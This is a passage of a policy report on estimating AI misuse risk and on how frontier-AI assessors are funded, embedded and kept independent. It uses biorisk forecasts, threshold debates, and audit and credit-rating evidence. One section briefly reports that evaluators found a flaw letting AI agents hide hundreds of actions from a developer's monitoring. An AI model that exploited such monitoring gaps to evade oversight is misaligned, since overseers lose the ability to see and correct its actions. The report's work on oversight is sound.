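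Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build the release decision into the formula. They calculate the harm from a model offered through a public API and multiply it by an exposure factor for each other form of release. The factor is below 1 for restricted access and can be above 1 for open weights. A single multiplier is convenient but can't describe a change that affects people unequally. In the worked example, going from strong safeguards to open weights multiplies the number of extra successes by 3.6 before counting newcomers, but that number stays the same for skilled people and rises from zero to 29 for unskilled people. The paper's more general formula allows a different factor for each type of attack, which would help if the assessor also separated attackers by skill. Anterola and colleagues chose their factors as illustrations and say that the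 calculation does not determine release decisions.

### Forecasts of biological risk with and without safeguards

Because biological attacks are rare, researchers have asked people to forecast them. In 2025, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 possible AI capabilities and for several safeguards.

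| What the experts assumed | Median chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows are a pair of conditional estimates of the kind an assessor needs. Taken at face value, they imply that the safeguards remove about 90% of the added risk. No single developer could achieve that reduction alone, because the scenario requires frontier models in general to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and the law to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA check their customers and orders.

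Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. If three experts' forecasts rise from 0.1% to 1.5%, from 0.3% to 0.4%, and from 2% to 2.1%, the median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, as in the study, even though two of the three experts think AI adds only 0.1 percentage points. To report how much a safeguard helps, the assessor should calculate the change in each expert's forecast and take the median of those changes.

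The lines on the institute's chart show a 95% confidence interval for the median, but readers could also mistake them for the spread of opinion. The interval would shrink if the institute surveyed more people, however much those people disagreed, and the spread of opinion is far wider. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* and again found a median of 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were 0.005% or less and a quarter were 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

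In the first study, an expert who gave a risk of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists must have thought a match had at most a one-in-five chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% is 0.3%. Most participants expected a match after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, so on the experts' own figures, the forecast for 2028 should have moved towards 1.5%. Yet the later survey, which began after August 2025, again found a median of 0.3%. The experts may not have contradicted themselves, because the later survey had different participants and a different question, which also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. But the result is a reason to doubt that a conditional forecast predicts what people will believe once the condition comes true.

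Parry and colleagues focused on the laboratory trial with novices. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, although the groups were small. When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed.

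The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of participants succeed with AI and 5% succeed without it. That fivefold uplift would raise their median risk estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The increase is reasonably small because laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker needs, and the question also covers accidents, which novices with chatbots do little to cause. An assessor who multiplied the total risk by the trial's uplift would get 1.5%, about twice the forecasters' figure.

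### From a capability to a number of deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sets out the steps from a test result to an estimated number of deaths. Its model covers individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It has six inputs: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share would be stopped, how many would try in a year, how likely an attack is to cause an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

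Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Without safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%). The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people have less training, and he assumes such people are much less likely to try.

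Righetti lists every input in a table and provides an online calculator where readers can change them. This makes some questionable choices easy to find. For example, Righetti assumes that AI helps attackers avoid the police, but uses the same share of attackers stopped with AI as without it. Righetti instead represents this help by doubling the rate at which people with less training attempt attacks. Readers who disagree can enter another figure, which they couldn't do if Righetti had published only the 1.0%.

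His central estimate of deaths with AI is 14,000 a year, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. The 14,000 is a median, but the mean matters more for decisions based on expected harm. The range implies a 5% chance of more than 305,000 deaths a year, which alone contributes over 15,000 to the mean. Including the minimum contribution from the rest of the distribution brings the mean to at least 22,000. Assessors should always say whether they are reporting the median or the mean.

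Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own inputs. Their median chance of an epidemic with AI was 0.6% a year, close to Righetti's, and their ranges were also wide. This is only mild support for his estimate, because the reviewers were working within his model. The Forecasting Research Institute also helped run the survey, so his results and the institute's are close but not independent. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological risk is too thin to support any numerical threshold. That seems right for a rule that would bind developers, but a range from 0.15% to 13% can still help somebody decide which input to study next.

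### Comparing the estimate with a threshold

Someone has to decide how much risk is too much. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment on draft guidance from NIST, Schuett, Williams and colleagues distinguish two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, while a capability threshold is a level of ability that a model may not reach without adequate safeguards. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people care about, and capability thresholds more reliable, because assessors can test for them. Since risk estimates are still poor, they advise against deciding on deployment by comparing an estimate with a risk threshold. They would use the risk threshold mainly to set the capability threshold.

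The same approach works for safeguards, and AISI has proposed setting thresholds on measurements of how well they work. In the worked example, suppose a regulator will accept 15 extra successes a year. The skilled group accounts for 11 regardless of the filters, which leaves 4 for the unskilled group. If all 900 unskilled people got through, they would add 29 successes, so the safeguards can let through about 14% of them, or 124 people. A red team can test whether the safeguards meet that limit before any crimes happen, which isn't possible for the limit of 15 successes a year.

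The threshold needs a clear unit, such as damage per incident or expected damage per year. Two state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, define catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB-53 applies this to damage from a single incident, whereas most estimates add up a year's losses. Righetti values his estimate of 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But an expected loss of $100 billion a year could come from a small chance of an enormous epidemic or from the near certainty of many smaller attacks, and a per-incident threshold would treat the two very differently.

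The assessor's definition of existing harm also matters. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If a regulator allowed a model to add 1% to existing losses, the limit would be $5 billion using the first figure and $166 million using the second.

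Developers' own thresholds are hard to compare for a similar reason. For cyberattacks, OpenAI bases its thresholds on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its threshold on the additional harm to expect. According to Anterola and colleagues, the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, and the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. An external assessor can avoid depending on developers' thresholds by publishing the harm estimate and the test results together, so that readers can apply whichever threshold they accept.

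### One number, a table or a ruling

Some readers want only to know whether the model is safe enough. A yes-or-no answer is easy to understand and hard to ignore, and a regulator with a legal duty to act may need one. But it requires a limit on acceptable harm, and choosing that limit is a political decision that the assessor has no special authority to make. An assessor who chooses the limit after seeing the results can also, perhaps without noticing, set it just above the estimated harm so that the model passes.

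A pass or fail decision based on the weighted estimate can also depend on a single assumption. With a limit of 15, the model in the worked example passes at 13.9 if the assessor leaves out newcomers and fails at 16.4 if the assessor counts them. The developer could then reverse the failure by persuading the assessor that the chance of open or stolen weights is 3% rather than 5%, and that strong safeguards are correspondingly more likely, which would lower the estimate to 14.8. The model would still have a 13% chance of exceeding the limit, because both configurations without strong safeguards exceed it. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount, which would be more informative here than the average.

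One weakness of a table is that people quote the row they like, and the developer will prefer the row showing 11 attacks a year. The assessor can make selective quoting harder by putting the important rows into one sentence at the top of the report: "We expect this model to add about 11 successful attacks a year while its present safeguards hold, and about 90 if its weights get out, which we think has a 5% chance of happening in the next 12 months."

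The table should therefore come first, with the weighted estimate below it for readers who need a total. The assessor should rule on whether the model is within a limit only if someone else set that limit before the tests began, and the ruling should also be conditional. In the example, the ruling would be that the model is within the limit as long as the strong safeguards stay in place on every route to the model.

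### Questions to ask of a finished report

- Which model version, safeguards and form of access does each figure apply to?
- Whom do the safeguards stop? A single block rate for everyone probably understates the risk from skilled people.
- What did the assessor assume that blocked people do next?
- Did the assessor count people who would try only because the model is available?
- How much of the total comes from the least likely configuration, and would the conclusion survive if its probability doubled? In the worked example, doubling the 5% raises the weighted estimate from 16.4 to about 20.
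- Is the central figure a mean or a median, and does the range show uncertainty about the risk or only about the average opinion of the people surveyed?
- Who supplied the inputs that matter most, and would that party have gained from a lower estimate?
- Can a reader recalculate the total with different inputs?
- If there is a ruling, who chose the limit, and when?
- On what date does the estimate expire, and who has promised to tell the assessor if something changes before then?

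## Who pays the assessor

Assessors have to pay for staff and computing, and the developer often has the most money and the most immediate use for the result. Developer funding can bias an estimate even if nobody lies, because much of the work involves choices that honest people could make differently.

The invented fraud example shows how much those choices can change the result. Suppose a developer plans to offer a hosted model to the public and has promised a filter but hasn't finished it. A strict assessor tests the model's capabilities thoroughly, finds a 3% chance of success, gives no credit for the filter and counts the 50 newcomers. A lenient assessor makes three of these choices differently.

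| What the assessor does | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Makes the strict choice each time | $35 million |
| Stops elicitation early, and so finds a 2.5% chance of success | $27.5 million |
| Also gives full credit for the promised filter, assuming it halves that chance | $8.75 million |
| Also tests the configuration for a limited launch, which attracts no newcomers | $2.5 million |

The lenient estimate is a fourteenth of the strict one, yet every sentence in the lenient report could be true.

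Deciding when to stop testing can have a similar effect. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, and the assessor runs ten attempts and considers one success or none reassuring. The chance of a reassuring result is about 15%. If the assessor accepts a reassuring result but responds to a worrying one by checking the equipment and running another ten, up to three sets in total, the chance of ending on a reassuring result rises to 38%. This can happen even if the assessor sincerely believes that the equipment was faulty. Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents it, regardless of who pays the assessor.

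Even an assessor paid a flat fee can lose money by writing an unfavourable report. Suppose a firm makes $2 million a year from assessing a developer, and expects an unfavourable report to cut its chance of being rehired from 90% to 70%. The report costs it $400,000 on average in the following year. If the firm also makes $50 million a year from other work with the developer, and thinks the report adds only a 5% risk of losing that work, the expected cost rises by $2.5 million. The expected loss from the other work is about six times the expected loss from the assessment fee.

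### Present arrangements

Developers still do most of the testing they publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers issue with new models, and finds that 68% were internal. The same small group of outside evaluators recurs across developers, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The paper counts only disclosed funding.

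METR relies mainly on donations and refuses any from employees of frontier developers. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no compensation for its risk assessments, and it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026).

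METR accepts free use of developers' models, including unreleased ones. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledged that this arrangement gives it a reason to keep up a "cordial relationship" with the companies. Donors could pay for the computing, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model. METR also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on the project the disclosure covered had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

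Taxpayers fund the government institutes, and some public money also reaches nonprofits. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that won a three-year European Commission contract to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The UK's AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies.

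A publicly funded institute doesn't risk losing a client, but politics can still affect its work. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, the Trump administration lifted a block on giving American models to the UK institute in the autumn of 2026. While the block lasted, the institute could not get early access to those models, whatever its budget. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may also dislike an alarming report as much as the developer does.

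### Accenture's ties to Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded assessor, which works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

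Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because, it says, the work is important and urgent. In the same announcement, the company said that pooled or government money would be better, as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. It had already proposed such funding in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, which adds that Accenture may work for other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own funds.

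Accenture already had a commercial reason to want Anthropic to do well. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organizations adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. Accenture could therefore lose consulting work if an evaluation discouraged customers from using Claude. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation mentioned this potential conflict.

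Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having both as partners makes Accenture less dependent on either, but it also gives the firm an interest in businesses buying frontier AI, whoever sells it. In Accenture's favour, a very large consulting firm could survive losing one client far more easily than a small nonprofit could, and it has a reputation to protect in its other work.

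### The open letter and the Forum's conditions

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the researchers' minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its pay and any other rewards should not depend on what it finds.

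Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, since a joint group with 30,000 trained staff is hard to call insignificant. Nothing public suggests that Accenture's pay depends on its findings. The letter does not rule out a flat fee from the developer, so Anthropic's direct payment is compatible with it. Direct payment is a practical compromise while no other source of money is ready, but it leaves the evaluator hoping to be rehired.

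The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a broader standard called AEF-1. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes it as a set of minimum operating conditions covering access to the model, pay that depends on the result, and recusal of people with a conflict of interest. Evaluators who adopt the standard also answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts. SecureBio follows its own principles, which expand on AEF-1, in every assessment. AEF-1 is voluntary, and SecureBio's four days with Astra show that an evaluator can disclose a poor condition without being able to change it.

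### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditors' incentives change comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who sent their reports to the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Other technicians later repeated some of the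 readings at a random sample of the plants, in visits known as back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time became more truthful only at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

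The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. A government that adopted only central payment could not count on the 80%.

### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default, which is closer to estimating misuse risk than a chimney reading is. They once made their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

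*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer. This is good evidence that the source of payment changed the ratings, but it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid.

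In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied how analysts' judgement affected the ratings of 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that banks divide into safer and riskier slices. A leading rating agency used a model to calculate how much of each bundle deserved the top rating of AAA, but its analysts could depart from the result. They frequently allowed a larger AAA slice than the model did, and were most generous where the model allowed least. The bundles with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. The study shows that analysts' judgement, the part of the work an outsider would find hardest to check, made some ratings too generous. It doesn't prove that fees caused the adjustments, since it had no comparison group in which investors paid for the ratings.

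The most relevant study for Accenture is *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015), which finds that rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, especially on very complex deals. Estimates of AI misuse are also complex, and the market for them has only a few large clients.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

Assessors whom a developer chooses and pays have a similar incentive to those in both cases, but the effect probably differs in size. Gujarat's auditors performed a cheap, routine service for plants that faced penalties if they broke a limit. AI assessors do specialized work under their own names, and many chose it because they worry about the risks. Few of them assess developers against a legal limit. If governments introduce one, the readings just below Gujarat's limit suggest checking for results that narrowly comply.

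Misuse estimates are also harder to check than pollution readings. In Gujarat, a second technician could put a probe in the same chimney. Nobody can observe next year's fraud in advance, and a serious biological attack may never happen, whether the estimate was good or bad. A second team can still repeat many of the steps behind an estimate, such as running the same tasks on the same checkpoint, spending longer on elicitation, or trying to get past the same filters. But it cannot check a guess about how many newcomers will take up crime, so that guess is where the assessor's leanings can affect the estimate most.

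Some pressures favour alarming findings. A nonprofit whose donors fear a catastrophe may raise less money after reporting that a model is harmless, and its staff may be slower to question a frightening result. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that the money comes from the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, so several assessors may feel the same pressure. An alarmed assessor can also inflate an estimate without lying, for example by applying the experts' uplift to every fraudster, which quadrupled the earlier estimate.

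The evidence for this upward pressure is much thinner than the evidence from Gujarat. Donors may care more about accuracy than alarm, and researchers who worry about biological risk have published reassuring results, including the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better than those without it. Personal ties are even harder to interpret. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those links might make METR gentler with Anthropic or reflect a shared belief that AI is dangerous, which would push METR's estimates up.

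A regulator could commission two assessments of the same model, one from a body paid by the developer and one from a body funded by donors worried about misuse. If the results are similar, neither source of funding is likely to explain them. If they differ, comparing the two bodies' choices step by step would show where the difference arises.

### Pooled funding and random assignment

With pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund instead of paying their assessors directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the fund choose and pay the assessors. It suggests contributions of about $10 million to $50 million, which by its figures is roughly 0.05% of a leading company's capital spending. Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in embedded evaluation, so a fund of the proposed size might cover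 conventional testing but would probably be too small to replace the Accenture arrangement.

A pooled fund removes the assessor's fear of losing one client. It does less about interests that developers share, because they might all prefer lenient assessors and could press the fund to hire them. Unless the law requires them to contribute, they could also threaten to stop. How well the fund resists this pressure depends largely on who sits on its board.

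Random assignment stops a developer from picking a lenient assessor. Gujarat had enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful, but if only three organizations can test a model's biological abilities properly, a developer can try to stay on good terms with all three. Developers will also want to reject some assessors on security grounds, and if they can do so freely, they can in effect choose their assessor. A regulator could still use random selection for smaller decisions, such as which assessments a second team will repeat.

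### Back-checks and cooling-off periods

Back-checks work by making leniency risky. If an assessor gains g from a lenient estimate, and the chance of being caught is q, the penalty L has to be large enough that

q × L > g

Suppose a second team repeats one assessment in five and recognizes leniency half the time, so q is 10%. If the firm in the earlier example is protecting only its fee, it gains $400,000 from leniency, and the penalty must exceed $4 million to deter it. If the firm is also protecting its side business, it gains $2.9 million, and the penalty must exceed $29 million. Losing the right to assess models might cost a specialist that much in the long run, but it would barely affect a firm that earns most of its money elsewhere. The open letter's proposed ban on other business with the developer would therefore make back-checks more effective as well as remove a conflict of interest.

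*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a supervisory body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The body could penalise an auditor by withdrawing its accreditation.

Cooling-off periods apply to people who move between an assessor and a developer. One argument for them is that an assessor may hope for a job at the developer. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that credit analysts who later joined a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they left, but not those of other companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

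A general ban on former employees of AI developers working as assessors would shrink the pool of experts. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. More of them would be available if former employees only had to wait a year before assessing their old employer and could assess other developers without restriction.

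### Disclosure and public registers

Disclosure is easy, and assessors can start immediately. Readers could not have worked out from METR's results that it had free computing; they know because METR disclosed it. But they still have to guess how much to adjust the estimate. Disclosure can also make bias worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in an experiment that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who did not, and that the people they advised did not allow for this enough.

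A disclosure is most useful when it names the choices the payer could have influenced. For example, "The developer paid for this work, chose the configuration and ended testing after five days" is more informative than "The developer paid for this work" because it shows readers which parts of the estimate to recalculate.

A public register of assessors can record their qualifications, owners and clients. It would also need to list each assessment when the developer commissions it; otherwise, a developer could hire three assessors, publish the most favourable report and say nothing about the others. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for a similar reason. The entry need not reveal the model's name or confidential details before launch, as long as it later shows that an assessment began and how it ended.

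Back-checks with a real penalty deserve priority among these remedies, because they can catch both leniency and alarmism, whatever the cause. Pooled funding removes one reason for leniency, but a fund that nobody checks could still pay for careless work.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's Code of Practice is the most specific about outside evaluation of models, but it has two main exceptions. Developers who sign it need not bring in an independent evaluator if the model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. Developers appoint the evaluator, so the code does not prevent them from choosing the one they expect to be most sympathetic.

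Illinois' SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires a developer to publish how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The annual compliance auditor can check that it has done so. But the audited company hires the auditor, as companies did in Gujarat before the experiment.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two acts in September 2026. One creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that check AI companies against safety criteria, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the acts. Whether the registry limits conflicts of interest over payment will depend on what auditors must enter in it and whether the state can remove them.

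The White House accord of 29 September commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary and has no means of enforcement. CNBC notes open questions about who will pay these assessors, what they may see and whom they will report to.

US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Independent verification organizations are a key provision, and Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the bill, wants the government to license them. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that without government oversight, assessors would come to depend on the large developers for revenue and begin "rubber-stamping". Licensing helps with penalties because the government can revoke a licence. But Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's approval to work, and under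 the old system they still reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter.

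## Assessors who work inside the developer

An assessor who takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. Testing a model through an API shows how the model answers, but not what the developer is building next or whether its managers plan to loosen a filter. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company, can learn much of this directly, but in return usually gives the developer some control over what the assessor publishes.

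### What an estimate gains

The most immediate benefit of working inside the developer is seeing which safeguards are actually running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that bioweapon filters had been missing from the contractor chats for eleven months. An outsider could have tested the public product throughout that time without noticing, while someone with access to the traffic records could have compared the list of products with the list of filters.

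Incident records would improve the weakest inputs. In the worked example of ransom attacks, the assessor had to guess how many people would get past relaxed filters and how many newcomers would try. A developer's records of banned accounts and flagged conversations are a better basis for both estimates than a guess, though they omit everyone the developer failed to notice. Access to unreleased models also lets the assessor test a stronger model before the public has it.

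Attending release debates helps an assessor forecast what the developer will do. Suppose the assessor in the ransom example learns of a plan to relax the filters and raises the probability of relaxed safeguards from 10% to 75%, leaving the probability of strong safeguards at 20%. The weighted estimate, without newcomers, rises from 13.9 extra successes a year to 23.3. Publishing the new figure beside the conditional estimates would more or less reveal the plan, because readers could work out that the probabilities had changed. The assessor can instead publish only the conditional estimates, which reveal nothing about the plan, and keep the forecast confidential.

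Short trials have uncovered faults that outsiders would have struggled to find. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

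Both trials were about controlling AI agents, not human misuse. But the same kind of access to code and staff would let an assessor check whether a biology filter covers every product, or whether anyone reads its alerts.

### GovAI's design questions

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., September 2026) sets out seven questions that a developer and an assessor have to settle. The paper came mainly from GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

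| Question | Main options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What can the assessor examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what the agents can do, and the models' alignment | At least these three, and later others, such as the security of the weights |
| How does the assessor get information? | Systems, staff and documents | All of them, with the access of employees who do similar work |
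| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance |
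| What does the public see? | Nothing, a notice that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or the government | A senior employee, then the board, and the government if they fail to act |

Under the paper's proposal, the developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The assessor would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction mattered to the conclusions. The developer would have to give the assessor a reason for refusing a request for information.

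Charnock and colleagues concentrate on risks from the developer's own use of AI, so an assessor of misuse would need to examine different things, with filters, identity checks and the handling of banned accounts among the priorities. Continuous access would be especially useful here because a misuse estimate can become outdated whenever the developer changes a filter, and an embedded assessor could learn of the change the same day. Unannounced checks could show how many people are reviewing flagged accounts at times such as a Sunday night.

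The main drawback for the developer is the risk to its secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building, and imposing cooling-off periods. OpenAI applied some of these measures in the summer trial, when its staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises. Such precautions can also affect the assessment. A supervisor learns what the assessor is looking at, and an employee may speak less freely with a supervisor in the room.

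### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly equivalent to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of assessor that Anthropic is creating. Assessors in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make redactions, which they can challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier, which has employee-like access and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

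Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, whereas UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as subjects that Anthropic can remove from METR's publications. The difference matters because an assessor who never sees something can't warn readers that it changes the conclusion.

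SecureBio, the assessor with the most relevant expertise on misuse, is in the lowest tier, which has the weakest rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Until then, SecureBio would need Anthropic's consent to publish a finding that the biology safeguards are weak.

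The terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Another said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms give METR much of what it wanted on redactions, but Anthropic still decides who gets into which tier.

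Six outside researchers can't read everything that a company of Anthropic's size produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs calls the arrangement a pilot and predicts that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with documents. The team could probably still examine one safeguard thoroughly. It should state which safeguards it examined, so that nobody mistakes its silence about the others for approval.

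### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded assessor relies on staff to explain what the documents leave out. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

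Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the researchers' recommendations. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

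Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers know only what the company told them. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and contact with an assessor can't excuse every breach.

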